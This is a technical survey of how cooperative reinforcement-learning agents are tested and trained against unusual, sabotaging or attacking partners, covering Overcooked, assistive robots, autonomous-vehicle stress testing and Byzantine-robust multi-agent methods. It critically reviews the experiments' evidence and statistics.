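RPG can also generate a population of partners. Giving each policy its own manipulator turns adversarial diversity into AD-RPG. Lauffer and colleagues used the cramped room to compare AD-RPG with adversarial diversity and with CoMeDi, which uses mixed-play to discourage sabotage.

| Method | Self-play score | Cross-play score |
|---|---|---|
| CoMeDi | 220 | 2 |
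| Adversarial diversity | 240 | 1.25 |
| AD-RPG | 240 | 240 |

In cross-play, agents trained with CoMeDi or adversarial diversity stood in front of the plate dispenser so that their partner couldn't finish a dish. These scores alone would suggest instead that the methods had found incompatible strategies. The authors conclude that the cramped room contains very little real diversity and that agents score badly together there only if training rewards them for sabotage.

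The second half of that conclusion is too strong. Their own attack found a self-play agent and a counterclockwise partner that score almost nothing together in the same room, and they don't regard that partner as a saboteur. More likely, clockwise and counterclockwise movement clash only when neither agent adapts. AD-RPG trains its policies simultaneously, and partner-play gives them practice with each other, so they may learn to work with partners moving in either direction. A cross-play score of 240 then shows that AD-RPG's agents don't sabotage, but not that the room has only one convention. A developer looking for a varied set of test partners would have got two policies that work perfectly together.

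STORM provides better evidence that CoMeDi sabotages, because a change to the game makes sabotage easy to recognise. Both players lose 0.1 points for every time step that either spends in the top-left square, and standing there never helps to match coins. CoMeDi's policy learned to go there in cross-play and collected a large negative score, while AD-RPG's agents avoided the square with every partner. A misunderstanding about coin colours could explain a cross-play score of zero but not a negative one.

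The original STORM illustrates rational diversity. After about 10,000 training episodes, the manipulators had led one policy to collect red coins and the other green, and the cross-play score dropped but never reached zero. When the two policies met, each first picked up its own colour, then changed course and gathered a matching coin, which gave them some chance of a reward. CoMeDi drove the cross-play score in this game to zero.

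The result may not be general, because CoMeDi's behaviour depends on the weight given to mixed-play, as the Balance Beam results showed. The table of settings in Lauffer and colleagues' paper covers only RPG, so it does not give the weight used for CoMeDi. A different weight might have reduced the sabotage in STORM or the kitchen.

Another experiment used AD-RPG to train robust agents. It trained five populations of two policies each and paired them with agents from self-play and ordinary adversarial diversity, averaging results over 1,000 games per pairing. In the forced coordination kitchen, two groups of self-play agents that differed only in how much randomness their training encouraged could not work together at all. When AD-RPG agents had to collect onions from their partner, they coped with every way of passing them. They also did better with each other than self-play agents did in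 coordination ring and counter circuit, the two kitchens with several workable strategies. This is good evidence for RPG as a training method, although most of the partners came from the same few algorithms.

### Checking that the partner is rational

RPG trains the test partner towards a best response, but Lauffer and colleagues have no proof that it gets there. A test partner halfway through learning is not rational under Definition 3.2, and a low score with it could reflect its own poor training. The manipulator makes it possible to check. Instead of discarding it, a tester can freeze it, train a new partner with it from scratch, and compare the two:

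$$\text{gap}=\max_{\mu'}V(\pi^M,\mu')-V(\pi^M,\mu)$$

A gap of zero would mean that the test partner is a best response to the manipulator. With partner-play, the comparison should use the weighted mixture of manipulator and tested agent that the test partner trained on. As with regret, a weak replacement partner makes the gap look smaller than it is.

A small gap means little unless the manipulator and the test partner also score well together. For example, if the manipulator has learned to do nothing in forced coordination, the gap is zero for every test partner. A manipulator need not be a good player. In the STORM experiments, its score rose only as far as was necessary to influence the policy it was training, and then levelled off. The return $V(\pi^M,\mu)$ is therefore worth reporting alongside the attack. Because the manipulator actually achieved this return with the test partner,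 it is also a lower bound on the partner's competence.

### Cost, scale and later work

Higher-order gradients are noisy when estimated from recorded play, so the experiments needed large batches of games to keep training stable. They also did not use PPO, the most common reinforcement learning algorithm in this field, because its clipping of large updates might distort the gradients that the manipulator relies on. Adversarial diversity made training about two times slower because it doubles the number of agents. AD-RPG was about three times slower than adversarial diversity, or about six times slower than training without either. The added training time grows roughly in line with the number of learning agents, so an attack on one frozen agent should take less time.

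All of these experiments used small environments. The networks for Overcooked and STORM had two layers of 64 units, and the Hanabi experiments used three or four colours instead of five, with agents that had no memory of earlier moves. The evidence for attacks on finished agents comes from the cramped room and the simplified STORM. Nobody appears to have shown that a manipulator can steer a large network through a long task, where the manipulator's influence on each learning step would be harder to estimate.

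Newer forms of opponent shaping might require less computation. Lauffer and colleagues point to methods that avoid higher-order gradients. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies* describes Advantage Alignment, which changes the quantity PPO uses to judge each action and works with more than two agents, continuous actions and partial observation. No one has tested whether it would give a manipulator enough control over a test partner. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026) instead trains robust agents with risk-adjusted objectives for both the agents and their adversaries, and derives an ordinary policy gradient for each.

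As of October 2026, no other group appears to have published a replication of RPG or a direct successor. Lauffer presented the method in June at the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Fellows' Spotlight* (2026), and the abstract describes the original algorithm. *JaxAHT* includes CoMeDi and ROTATE but not RPG, so the comparison between RPG and CoMeDi still comes only from one group's experiments.

That comparison now matters beyond the original paper because *JaxAHT* includes CoMeDi policies among the standard teammates it uses to score other agents. It checks a teammate's quality by estimating the return of a best response, and a partner that blocks only outsiders would pass that check. If any of its CoMeDi teammates behave like the ones in the cramped room, some agents will lose points for failing to work with a partner that sabotages them.

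## Requiring the partner to behave like people

The rationality constraint requires only that a test partner work well with some possible teammate. Neither the partner nor that teammate has to resemble anyone the tested agent will meet. The cook who circles the cramped room counterclockwise meets the constraint, although few people would keep colliding with a colleague for a whole episode.

People also act in ways that no sensible teammate would. They forget which pot is ready, press the wrong key or stop to answer the phone. In the study by Liang and colleagues, about half of the 80 Overcooked players described themselves as novices, and scores rose with practice. A search for rational partners is unlikely to produce one who is still learning the controls, and a high competence bound would exclude such a partner. A developer whose agent will work with the public still needs to know how it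 copes with these people.

### Edge cases written by hand

One early answer was to write the unusual partners by hand. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021) borrowed unit testing from software engineering, where a programmer writes down an awkward input and the output it should produce. For each of their Overcooked tests, they specified a situation and what the agent should do in it within a time limit. In some tests the partner stands still or acts at random, and the agent should take over its jobs. In another, the partner blocks a dispenser, and the agent should get the object it needs from a counter instead.

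The blocking partner in that last test acts much like the saboteurs that unrestricted searches find, but the researchers left a way around it, so a failure counts against the agent. They saw no good way to generate such partners automatically, because an unrestricted adversary could simply block the kitchen and a restricted one might not resemble real people.

None of the trained agents scored above 65% on the tests. A hand-designed planning agent scored 86% on unusual situations, 95% on unusual partners and 75% on tests that require remembering what the partner did earlier, so most of the tests can be passed. Starting training episodes from situations in recorded human games improved the agents' test scores, but their average reward with simulated people stayed the same or fell, so average reward alone would have missed the improvement.

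Hand-written tests find only the flaws that somebody thought of. Knott and colleagues also dropped the few situations where the right response was unclear, such as whether to fetch a plate or an onion when the partner is holding nothing.

### Trading damage against naturalness

A search can go beyond what a designer imagines, but it needs some measure of realism. He, Erickson and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Assistive Robustness Via the Natural-Adversarial Frontier*, proposed one for robots that give people physical help. Their method, RIGID, starts from recordings of a reference person working with the robot. It then looks for a simulated person who lowers the robot's reward without moving very differently from the reference. If $\mu_0$ is the reference person's policy, the problem is

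$$\min_\mu V(\pi,\mu)\quad\text{subject to}\quad D(\mu\,\|\,\mu_0)\le\delta$$

Here $D$ is a divergence, which measures how much two patterns of behaviour differ, and $\delta$ is the largest difference the developer allows. He and colleagues argue that no single $\delta$ is right. A tight limit finds little beyond what the robot already met in training, and a loose one finds absurd motions that would break most policies. They therefore replace the limit with a price $\lambda$ on unnatural behaviour:

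$$\max_\mu\big[-V(\pi,\mu)-\lambda D(\mu\,\|\,\mu_0)\big]$$

At $\lambda=0$ this is the unrestricted search, and with a very large $\lambda$ the test partner simply copies the reference person.

A classifier estimates the divergence from examples of each policy's behaviour. It learns to output −1 for the reference person's behaviour and +1 for the test partner's, while the test partner learns to make the two hard to tell apart. If a posture has frequency $p$ in the test partner's behaviour and $p_0$ in the reference, the output that minimises the classifier's squared error is

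$$\frac{p-p_0}{p+p_0}$$

The classifier outputs 0 for a posture that is equally common in the test partner and the reference person, 0.5 for one that is three times as common in the test partner, and 1 for one that the reference person never adopts. The penalty depends on the square of this output. After training, a partner's naturalness is the share of its behaviour that the classifier labels as the reference person's.

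This classifier has no memory, so it scores each moment separately. A person who pulls their arm away every time the robot is about to touch it might still score as natural if each posture is ordinary. He et al. acknowledge that their search mostly finds unusual states and could miss subtler patterns over time.

### The frontier and the area under it

RIGID trains test partners at many values of $\lambda$, from 0.00001 to 10. Naturalness tends to jump as $\lambda$ rises, so RIGID then trains more partners at values where the jump is largest. Each robot takes 54 separate training runs, which together use 648 processor-core hours.

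A made-up example shows where the jumps come from. Suppose only three test partners are possible.

| Test partner | Return with the robot | Divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Flails both arms | 0 | 0.9 |
| Leans away from the robot | 30 | 0.6 |
| Reaches out early | 50 | 0.1 |

The search picks the partner that flails when $\lambda$ is below 62.5 and the one that reaches out early when it is above. It never picks the partner that leans away, because one of the other two always scores higher. A search with a fixed limit of $\delta=0.6$ would have found the partner that leans away. Sweeping $\lambda$ can therefore miss failures that sweeping $\delta$ would catch, although in practice the randomness of training scatters the results and may reveal some of these failures anyway.

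He and colleagues then plot every partner they found, with naturalness on one axis and damage to the robot's reward, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, on the other. The outermost points form the natural-adversarial frontier. No other partner in the plot is both more natural and more damaging than one on this frontier. A robust robot's frontier drops steeply, because only very unnatural partners can make it fail.

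The area under the frontier condenses this into one number, where lower is better, but it weights every level of naturalness equally. One robot might fail completely with any partner whose naturalness is below 0.5 and never with a more natural one. Another might lose half its performance with every partner. Both have an area of 0.5, but a hospital would much prefer the first. He and colleagues themselves advise looking at the whole curve, since the area can hide a rare but dangerous partner.

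### The itch-scratching study

The test task came from Assistive Gym, the physics simulation of robots that help people. A robot arm mounted on a seat has to scratch an itch on the arm of the person sitting there, and only the person knows where the itch is. The team gains reward when the robot scratches the right place and loses reward when it touches the body anywhere else. Robots trained with one simulated person succeeded with that person almost every time, but RIGID found many partners with naturalness scores between 0.4 and 0.8 that made them fail.

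To see whether people could do more damage, He and colleagues had eight novice users take the person's place in virtual reality, and then had one of their own team try to make the robot fail as an expert attacker. For both robots, everything these nine people did fell inside the frontier, so RIGID had found partners that were as natural and more damaging. The expert found the robot with the larger area easier to break, and needed only to extend an arm to do it.

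That is encouraging, but the search was compared with only one attacker. The eight novices wanted their itch scratched and weren't trying to cause trouble. An attacker with more time, or a different idea of what might confuse the robot, could still find behavior outside the frontier.

Another fifteen novices checked the naturalness scores. They were shown the reference person's motion, then one of RIGID's partners and one of the virtual reality users with a similar score, and chose which was closer to the reference. They saw little difference between the two. But they compared single still frames, so they tested the classifier's judgement of postures and couldn't have noticed an odd sequence of movements.

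He et al. also used RIGID to compare four ways of training the robot. The search supplied all the partners for this comparison, and no people took part.

| How the robot trained | Area under the frontier | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| With one simulated person | 0.630 | 1.00 |
| With three simulated people | 0.584 | 0.83 |
| PALM | 0.668 | 0.95 |
| With one simulated person, then with failures RIGID found | 0.473 | 1.00 |

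PALM, an earlier method, trains the robot with varied simulated people and teaches it to recognise each one's habits. He and colleagues say that the existing methods improve on ordinary training as measured by the area. Training with three simulated people does, but PALM's area of 0.668 is worse than the 0.630 of the robot that trained with only one. PALM also has a lower success rate than that robot, so these figures don't support their suggestion that it trades performance for robustness. The comparison isn't quite even, because PALM's robot practised with itches anywhere on both arms, while the basic task has only two itch positions. He and colleagues also give no margin of error for the areas, although they warn that the frontier varies from run to run, so the gap between 0.630 and 0.584 may be noise.

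The last robot had an advantage because it had practised with partners found by the same kind of search later used to test it. Its result is still useful because RIGID searches for low return rather than high cooperative regret, so a developer can't tell from a frontier alone whether any robot could have helped these people. The drop from 0.630 to 0.473 suggests that better training could have avoided part of the loss.

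### Whose behaviour counts as natural

The reference person in this study was a program. He et al. produced it by training a simulated person and a robot together until they worked well as a pair, then recorded 40 episodes (about ten minutes) of it with the robot under test. "Natural" here means hard to distinguish from this one program. When they repeated the joint training with other random seeds, the simulated people moved differently, so the same human gesture could count as natural or not depending on the seed.

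The virtual reality study doesn't settle the matter, because the novices had watched the reference person, which was a program, and been told to move in a similar way. The raters then judged closeness to that same program. A patient who has a tremor or flinches at a robot arm might score as highly unnatural while behaving like many other patients. RIGID could use recordings of real people instead of the program, which He and colleagues recommend as the next step. Those recordings would have to include people reacting to a robot that makes mistakes, because a classifier trained only on smooth sessions would have no examples of how people behave when a session goes badly.

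### Searching a model of possible partners

GOAT (Generative Online Adversarial Training), the method in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, deals with realism before the search begins. It builds on the generative model of partners that Liang and colleagues developed for training. An encoder turns a recorded game into a short list of numbers (16 in GOAT) that captures how a player behaved. A decoder then acts as a player, choosing each action based on that list and the game so far. A new list produces a new partner, which may blend habits from several recorded players.

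GOAT freezes this model and trains a small adversary whose only choice is which list $z$ to feed it. The adversary looks for the largest value of

$$V(\mu_z,\mu_z)-V(\pi,\mu_z)$$

where $\mu_z$ is the partner that the model produces from $z$. This is cooperative regret with the partner's self-play score in place of the best response's return. A copy can't be a better teammate than a best response, so the true regret is at least this large.

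The shortcut makes the search overlook specialists. A cook that fills the pot but never serves earns nothing with a copy of itself, so the estimated regret can't rise above zero, however badly the tested agent plays with it. A person might well play like that, and a teammate who did the serving could score well.

The evidence for the GOAT training method is that its agents work well with people. Forty participants each played six rounds of Overcooked, with a different agent in every round. In the multi-strategy counter, a layout where players can make onion or tomato soup, GOAT's agent scored 38% higher than the previous best, an agent trained with randomly chosen partners from the same kind of model. In the counter circuit layout, the two did not differ significantly ($p=0.349$), and GOAT's agent scored about the same as one trained directly on the simulated population behind the model.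 The paper suggests that all three were close to the best possible score there.

Some of the study's other figures are harder to believe. The paper reports a $p$-value of about $10^{-180}$ for the comparison with CoMeDi in the multi-strategy counter. Forty people playing one round each with an agent produce at most forty scores for it, and no plausible difference between two sets that small would give such an extreme $p$-value. The test may have treated many measurements from one game as independent. The 38% gain is easier to interpret, but its precision is uncertain for the same reason.

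### Can the model produce a saboteur?

The GOAT paper argues that its partners cannot, by design, sabotage the game, because the adversary cannot alter the model and the model has learned only from cooperative play. It is true that the adversary cannot alter the model, but whether sabotage is ruled out also depends on whether the recordings contain only cooperative play and on how the model behaves when given a list unlike any in its training.

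In the cramped room, Lauffer and colleagues observed CoMeDi policies that stood in front of the plate dispenser when paired with an outsider. A model trained on those policies would learn to block the dispenser too. Because the decoder takes account of the game so far, the model could also learn to block it only after a failed handshake. Such a partner would score well with its copy and badly with the tested agent, which is the combination the adversary searches for. Freezing the model would preserve the sabotage. A developer could introduce it by accident, since Liang and colleagues trained some of their models on CoMeDi's policies.

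GOAT's own recordings for Overcooked came from a different population, whose training encouraged variety and did not reward agents for failing with partners from outside the population, so deliberate sabotage is unlikely. But the recordings paired every member with every other, including pairs that might have got in each other's way. Some of the recorded games may therefore not have been cooperative, even though the agents were trained to cooperate.

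A frozen model can also behave oddly when the adversary feeds it extreme numbers. Apparently to prevent this, GOAT limits the range of the lists and penalises the adversary for straying from the values the model normally uses. The search for the lowest return found the partner that stood idle in a corner, which is further evidence that the model can generate useless partners. The regret objective, not the frozen model, keeps the adversary away from that partner.

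A brittle partner would be harder to exclude than one that sabotages the game. If the model reproduces a self-play agent that freezes when a plate sits on an unusual counter, that partner will score well with a copy of itself and badly with a tested agent that leaves a plate there. A person wouldn't have frozen, so the low score reflects the partner's flaw more than the tested agent's ability. Anyone using GOAT as a test should watch the highest-regret partners play and try them with several other agents.

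The model also leaves out any behavior missing from the recordings. CoMeDi's population for the multi-strategy counter never learned to use tomatoes, because a cook who adds an onion to someone else's tomato soup can ruin it permanently. The generative model that Liang and colleagues trained on that population never used tomatoes either, a problem they call "garbage in, garbage out". An agent that can't use tomatoes could therefore pass a test based on this model and then fail with a person who uses them.

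For the same reason, a model trained on simulated players is only as realistic as those players, and Liang and colleagues note that self-play often produces conventions no human would use. They adjusted one of their models with a small set of human games and then drew partners from around the average of the human players. When paired with real people, the agent trained on these partners scored higher on average than the matching agent without human data in both counter circuit (91.1 points versus 81.1) and the multi-strategy counter (93.1 versus 88.3), though the second gap is small given standard errors of about 3 points. GOAT's study did not include the agent that used human data, so it does not show whether searching for difficult partners helps more than making ordinary ones more human.

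### Looking for the most likely failure

A partner can resemble people in every respect and still do something that happens once in a million journeys. Engineers who test aircraft and cars have approached realism through probability instead. Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to find the most likely sequence of events that ends in a failure:

$$\max_{a_1,\dots,a_T}\ \sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(a_t\mid s_t)\quad\text{subject to a failure occurring}$$

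Here $a_t$ is everything the tester controls at step $t$, such as a pedestrian's movements and the errors in a car's sensors, and $p$ is a model of how likely each of these is. A route to a collision that requires two unusual steps, each with a probability of 0.1, has a probability of 0.01. A route that requires one step with a probability of 0.05 is five times as likely, so the search ranks it higher, even if the first route leads to a worse collision.

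*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) applies the method to ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of possible mid-air collisions, and reports that the results contributed to the system's certification. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) presents the method as a general way to find failures without simplifying the scenario. In both settings, others on the road or in the air also want to avoid a collision, so the problem of a partner acting against its own interest arises here too.

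In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019) tried the method on a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing. The search received a small penalty at each step for unlikely actions and a penalty of at least 10,000 if the episode ended without a collision. In their very simple model, a pedestrian on average keeps walking at the same speed in the same direction, whatever the car does, and any change of pace or direction counts as a deviation.

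The search found collisions in all three scenarios. In two of them the pedestrian was to blame, so Koren and colleagues found nothing to improve in the car. In one of these, a person walked into the road and then turned towards the car. The remaining scenario exposed a flaw in the car, which ignored pedestrians until they had stepped off the kerb and then had too little time to brake. Koren and colleagues suggested fixing this by letting the car look beyond the edge of the road.

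A probability model doesn't by itself exclude failures that the tested system could not have prevented. If the car drives well, the most likely collision may be one where somebody walks into it. A model that assumes pedestrians ignore traffic will also overestimate the chance that someone walks into a car's path, because real pedestrians watch for cars.

The probability of the most likely failure is also a poor measure of how often the system fails. One car might have a single route to a collision, with a probability of 1 in 1,000. Another might have 500 routes, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000, which add up to 1 in 20. The second car would look safer if they were compared only by their most likely failures, although it crashes fifty times as often.

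### Counting only failures that are the vehicle's fault

Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, added a fault criterion. They took it from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules that assigns responsibility for accidents. The rules calculate a minimum safe distance from each party's speed, reaction time and braking power. Once two parties are too close both lengthwise and sideways, each has to respond properly, for example by braking at least as hard as a stated minimum. The tester records the fraction $f$ of time steps in which the car failed to do so, and a collision counts only if this fraction is high enough:

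$$E_{\text{fault}}=\{\tau\in E:\ f(\tau)>f_{\text{crit}}\}$$

$E$ is the set of all episodes that end in a collision, $\tau$ is one episode, and the tester chooses $f_{\text{crit}}$.

Corso and colleagues drew 1,000 episodes from a search with this fault criterion and 1,000 from the ordinary search. In the most common collisions from the ordinary search, the car had done nothing wrong. For example, a pedestrian walked into its side as it passed. With the fault criterion, the car had broken the rules in every collision, and in most it had done so for more than a quarter of the episode. In one, sensor noise kept the car from stopping for a person who had walked out in front of it.

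The printed formula may have a sign error. If an episode has no qualifying collision, the formula subtracts more reward the more improperly the car behaved, even though the text implies that the search should move towards improper behaviour. The results suggest that the search worked, but anyone reusing the formula should check the sign.

In a separate experiment with two cars and two pedestrians, they gave the search a reward for finding failures that differed from those it had already found. Without this reward, all 25 failures involved a pedestrian moving too close to a stopped car. With it, 15 were of the same kind, but 4 involved a car that failed to brake for a pedestrian and 6 involved the second car following too closely. Rewarding variety alone can uncover real faults, but someone still has to separate them from accidents that no driver could have avoided.

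The fault criterion serves the same purpose as cooperative regret, but the two can give different results because regret depends on whether another driver would have done better, while fault depends on whether this driver broke a rule. Judging fault takes much less computation, since it doesn't require training a best response for every pedestrian. But it requires rules that people already accept, and Overcooked has none about which cook steps aside. Knott and colleagues had to supply such rules by stating the correct response for each situation, so they dropped ambiguous situations.

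A car can also follow every rule and still hit someone a more careful driver would have avoided. The rules that Corso and colleagues used apply only once the distance has become unsafe. A driver who sees children playing by the kerb will often slow down before any of them runs out. A car that keeps its speed breaks no rule at that point, and if a child then runs out and the car brakes as hard as the rules require, the search won't count the collision.

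## Testing against faulty, hostile and self-interested teammates

The restrictions described so far help a developer exclude partners that ruin the team's work, but sometimes the developer needs to test against those partners. A delivery robot can stall in a doorway, an intruder can take control of one drone in a swarm, and a purchasing agent may act for a company whose interests differ from its partner's. A test that excludes harmful behaviour doesn't show how an agent would handle these cases.

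A threat model makes a test with a faulty, hostile or self-interested teammate credible by stating what the teammate wants, knows and can do. For example, a cook who stands in front of the plate dispenser all day is a believable model of a robot that has broken down there, though not of a working teammate.

### What a threat model has to specify

A usable threat model specifies how many agents are affected, what the attacker controls and sees, how long the disruption lasts, and whether the attacker must avoid detection. In *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) measured how much some of these choices matter. They trained teams with three common algorithms on 18 simulated tasks involving robot hands, drone swarms, traffic control and power grids, then disturbed the teams in 13 ways. Six disturbances corrupted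 what the agents observed, six changed their actions, and one varied the environment.

The strength of each attack on the agents' actions had a stated limit. If $\pi$ is an agent's own policy and $\hat\pi$ the attacker's, the agent follows

$$(1-\varepsilon)\pi+\varepsilon\hat\pi$$

Li and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to 0.1 when they disturbed every agent and to 0.2 when they disturbed only one. In the second case, the attacker chooses roughly one action in five.

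Robustness to one kind of disturbance did not carry over to others, so describing a team as "robust" is of little use without naming the threat model. A team that coped with noise in every agent's actions could still fail when a single agent received corrupted observations. Teams that cooperated better under normal conditions tended to withstand mild disturbances better, but this link weakened as the disturbances grew.

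The duration of a fault matters because a team may cope badly while the fault lasts and still recover well. Li and colleagues measure this ability to recover, which they call resilience, by starting the team in a situation that a disturbance has produced and letting the team continue without further disturbance. Some of their teams recovered from many such situations but failed under a persistent disturbance, and others did the reverse. If a cook's gripper jams for ten seconds, the developer mostly needs to know whether the team resumes work afterwards.

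Attackers also differ in whether they belong to the team. In *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence* (2023), the attacker controlled one team member and misled the rest without access to their parameters. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning in Multi-party Open Systems* (2025), Peng, Zheng and colleagues used bystanders that take no part in the tested agents' task, see only part of the surroundings and cannot tamper with any agent's software. The researchers rewarded these attackers for visible signs of trouble, such as damage and delay.

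These bystanders reduced the tested agents' win rate by 87% to 96% on four StarCraft II maps. In simulated driving, they reduced the success rate by 80% on a highway and 40% at an intersection. The threat model is realistic for driving, since anyone can take a car onto a public road. Peng and colleagues report that existing defences did not stop the attack, so it is unclear how much of the harm a better agent could have avoided.

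### When nobody knows which teammate is faulty

Agents are rarely told when a teammate has failed, but treating every teammate as unreliable is inefficient when most of them work properly.

Suppose a cook earns 60 points if it fetches its own onions. If it relies on a colleague to fetch them, it earns 100 points when the colleague works properly and nothing when the colleague is faulty. If the colleague is faulty in one game out of ten, a cook that plans for the worst fetches its own onions and always earns 60, while one that relies on the colleague averages 90.

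A cook that watches what happens can do better still. Say that a working colleague misses 20% of its deliveries and a faulty one misses 90%. After one missed delivery, Bayes' rule puts the probability of a fault at

$$\frac{0.1\times0.9}{0.1\times0.9+0.9\times0.2}=\frac13$$

After two misses in a row, the probability is about 0.69. If the same payoffs apply to the rest of the game, relying on the colleague is worthwhile only while it is below 0.4. The cook should therefore overlook one missed delivery and fetch its own onions after the second.

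In what game theorists call a Bayesian game, each player has a private type, such as "working" or "faulty", and the others update their beliefs about it as they watch. *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (2023) applied this idea to teams of learning agents. In computing, a "Byzantine" component may fail in any way, including by misleading the others. In the paper's method, EIR-MAPPO, each agent maintains a belief about which teammates are compromised and adapts its play accordingly.

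EIR-MAPPO prepares a team only for a compromised teammate that does as much damage as it can. Kazari and Dán (2026), in *Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries*, point out that real faults are often milder and real attackers may have other goals. A team trained against the most damaging teammate can respond poorly in these cases. Training may also fail to find the most damaging teammate, leaving the team prepared for an attacker that is neither typical nor the most dangerous.

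### Sorting attackers by severity

In Kazari and Dán's own training method, BATPAL (Bayesian Type-Partitioned Adversarial Learning), at most one agent is compromised, and it stays compromised for the whole episode. The other agents don't know which agent it is or what its goal is.

An attacker could have infinitely many goals, so BATPAL groups attackers by the harm they do to a fixed reference team, $\pi_0$, which has trained without attackers. Let $V_{\max}$ be that team's normal return and $V_{\min}$ the lowest return that an attacker in a given seat can force on it. An attacker with policy $\rho$ then has severity

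$$\eta(\rho)=\frac{V_{\max}-V(\pi_0,\rho)}{V_{\max}-V_{\min}}$$

In a kitchen where these returns are 240 and 0, an attacker that leaves the reference team with 150 points has a severity of 90/240, or 0.375. BATPAL divides the severity scale into equal bands. With four bands, this attacker falls in the one from 0.25 to 0.5, which covers attackers that leave the reference team with 120 to 180 points. A team of five then has 21 possibilities, because either any one of the five agents is compromised at one of four severity levels, or no agent is compromised.

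Each band is represented by the attacker that does the most damage to the team now in training, $\pi$:

$$\min_\rho V(\pi,\rho)\quad\text{subject to}\quad l\le V(\pi_0,\rho)\le h$$

Here $l$ and $h$ are the limits of the band, 120 and 180 in the example. The attacker has to play with the reference team to establish whether it belongs in the band, and with the current team to measure how much damage it does.

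The lower limit also acts as a competence bound, although Kazari and Dán don't present it as one. The reference team earns at least $l$ with every attacker in the band, without needing to know that there is an attacker, so some team can. If a tested team earns 40 points with an attacker from the example band, at least 80 points of the loss were avoidable. In the most severe band, however, $l$ equals $V_{\min}$, so the guarantee is empty, and a low score may mean only that the attacker blocked the plates.

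Kazari and Dán use similar reasoning to limit the regret. In a fully visible game with $K$ bands, consider a team that has prepared for the worst attacker in band $k$. Compared with a team that knows exactly which attacker it faces, it loses at most

$$\frac{k}{K}\,(V_{\max}-V_{\min})$$

In the kitchen, this is 60 points for the mildest of the four bands and 240 for the most severe. The result assumes the team knows which seat is compromised and which band the attacker is in, but a team trained with BATPAL has to work out both.

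Attackers that reduce the team's score by the same amount can behave differently. One cook might hide the plates while another keeps taking the wrong ingredients, and the team would need to respond differently to each. BATPAL trains with only one representative attacker per severity band, so its training could leave out either of these behaviors.

The formula also allows something like a handshake, in which an attacker stays within a mild band by behaving well around the reference team, then does much more harm to a team that acts differently. A severity label may therefore be a poor guide to the harm an attacker does to other teams. In Level-Based Foraging, attackers from the mildest band cut an ordinary team's score from 0.97 to 0.38, where 0 and 1 are the lowest and highest scores in the comparison.

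### How the attackers and the team learn

BATPAL first trains the reference team with MAPPO, a standard method for cooperative agents. It then trains the attackers and a new team together, repeating these steps:

1. Choose one band's attacker at random and let it play with both the reference team and the current team.
2. If its return with the reference team is safely inside the band, change the attacker so that the current team earns less, with a penalty that rises steeply near either limit.
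3. If the return is outside the band or too close to a limit, ignore the current team and move the attacker back towards the middle of the band.
4. Train a belief network to guess, from what an agent has seen so far, which teammate is compromised and how severely.
5. Give that guess to the agents as an extra input, and adjust their policy to earn more.

The penalty in step 2 is a pair of logarithms:

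$$-\lambda\log\big(V(\pi_0,\rho)-l\big)-\lambda\log\big(h-V(\pi_0,\rho)\big)$$

Each term grows without limit as the attacker approaches an edge of the band, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the penalty counts.

Kazari and Dán prove that a version of the attacker's search with carefully chosen step sizes settles at a point where small changes no longer help the attacker, though a more damaging attacker may exist in the band. Calculating those step sizes takes too much computation in practice, so the working algorithm relies on the clipping in PPO to keep each update small.

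### Results with unfamiliar attackers

Kazari and Dán tested BATPAL on foraging, a navigation task and two StarCraft II battles. They compared it with ordinary MAPPO, EIR-MAPPO and two other methods for training robust agents. Three of the attackers were new to every team. One only minimised the team's reward, and the other two also tried, to different degrees, to look like normal teammates. The table gives the percentage of games won in a battle with five agents. The last column shows results for a team that had trained against that particular attacker and knew it was coming.

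| Attacker | BATPAL | EIR-MAPPO | MAPPO | Forewarned team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98 | 96 | 96 | 100 |
| Open saboteur | 72 | 35 | 0 | 75 |
| Partly disguised | 52 | 27 | 10 | 83 |
| More disguised | 71 | 56 | 38 | 90 |

BATPAL showed no loss of performance when all the agents worked properly. Over the four tasks and three new attackers, it did better than the four methods that had no forewarning in 11 of 12 comparisons. Kazari and Dán also write that it almost always beats the other robust methods against the attackers those methods trained with, but their figures show it ahead in only 7 of these 12 comparisons.

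The open saboteur did the most damage to the MAPPO team, which cannot adapt to an attacker. But the partly disguised saboteur did more damage than the open one to BATPAL's team, both in this battle and in two of the other three tasks. This is probably because BATPAL's team relies on recognising a bad teammate, and a disguised one is harder to recognise. A developer who tested such a team only with an open saboteur would overestimate its robustness.

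The forewarned team won 83% of games with the partly disguised attacker, 31 percentage points more than BATPAL's team. Part of that gap was unavoidable, because a team without a warning has to spend some of the battle working out whom to distrust.

Removing the belief network reduced the win rate with the open saboteur from 72% to 33%. A version that received the true severity instead of a guess won only 34%. Kazari and Dán explain that the severity label describes how harmful an attacker is, not what it does, so agents that rely on it can make mistakes with an attacker they haven't met. Another version of the team trained with four fixed attackers from the same family as the disguised ones. It won only 14% of games with the partly disguised attacker, even though the fixed attackers had been chosen for their variety.

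BATPAL is designed to train robust teams, but its bands would also work for testing. A developer could freeze a finished team, train a new attacker for each band, and report the team's score against each one. This would show how the team copes with a teammate that is only slightly off, which a search for the worst saboteur would not show.

### A rational partner that does harm

A teammate can also cause harm because it has something to gain, as in the game of chicken from Lauffer and colleagues. The tested agent chooses the row, and its payoff comes before the partner's in each cell.

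| | Partner gives way | Partner keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| **Tested agent gives way** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **Tested agent keeps going** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

If the tested agent gives way with probability $p$, its partner earns $p-10(1-p)$ on average by keeping going and $-(1-p)$ by giving way. The partner therefore does better by keeping going whenever $p$ is above 0.9.

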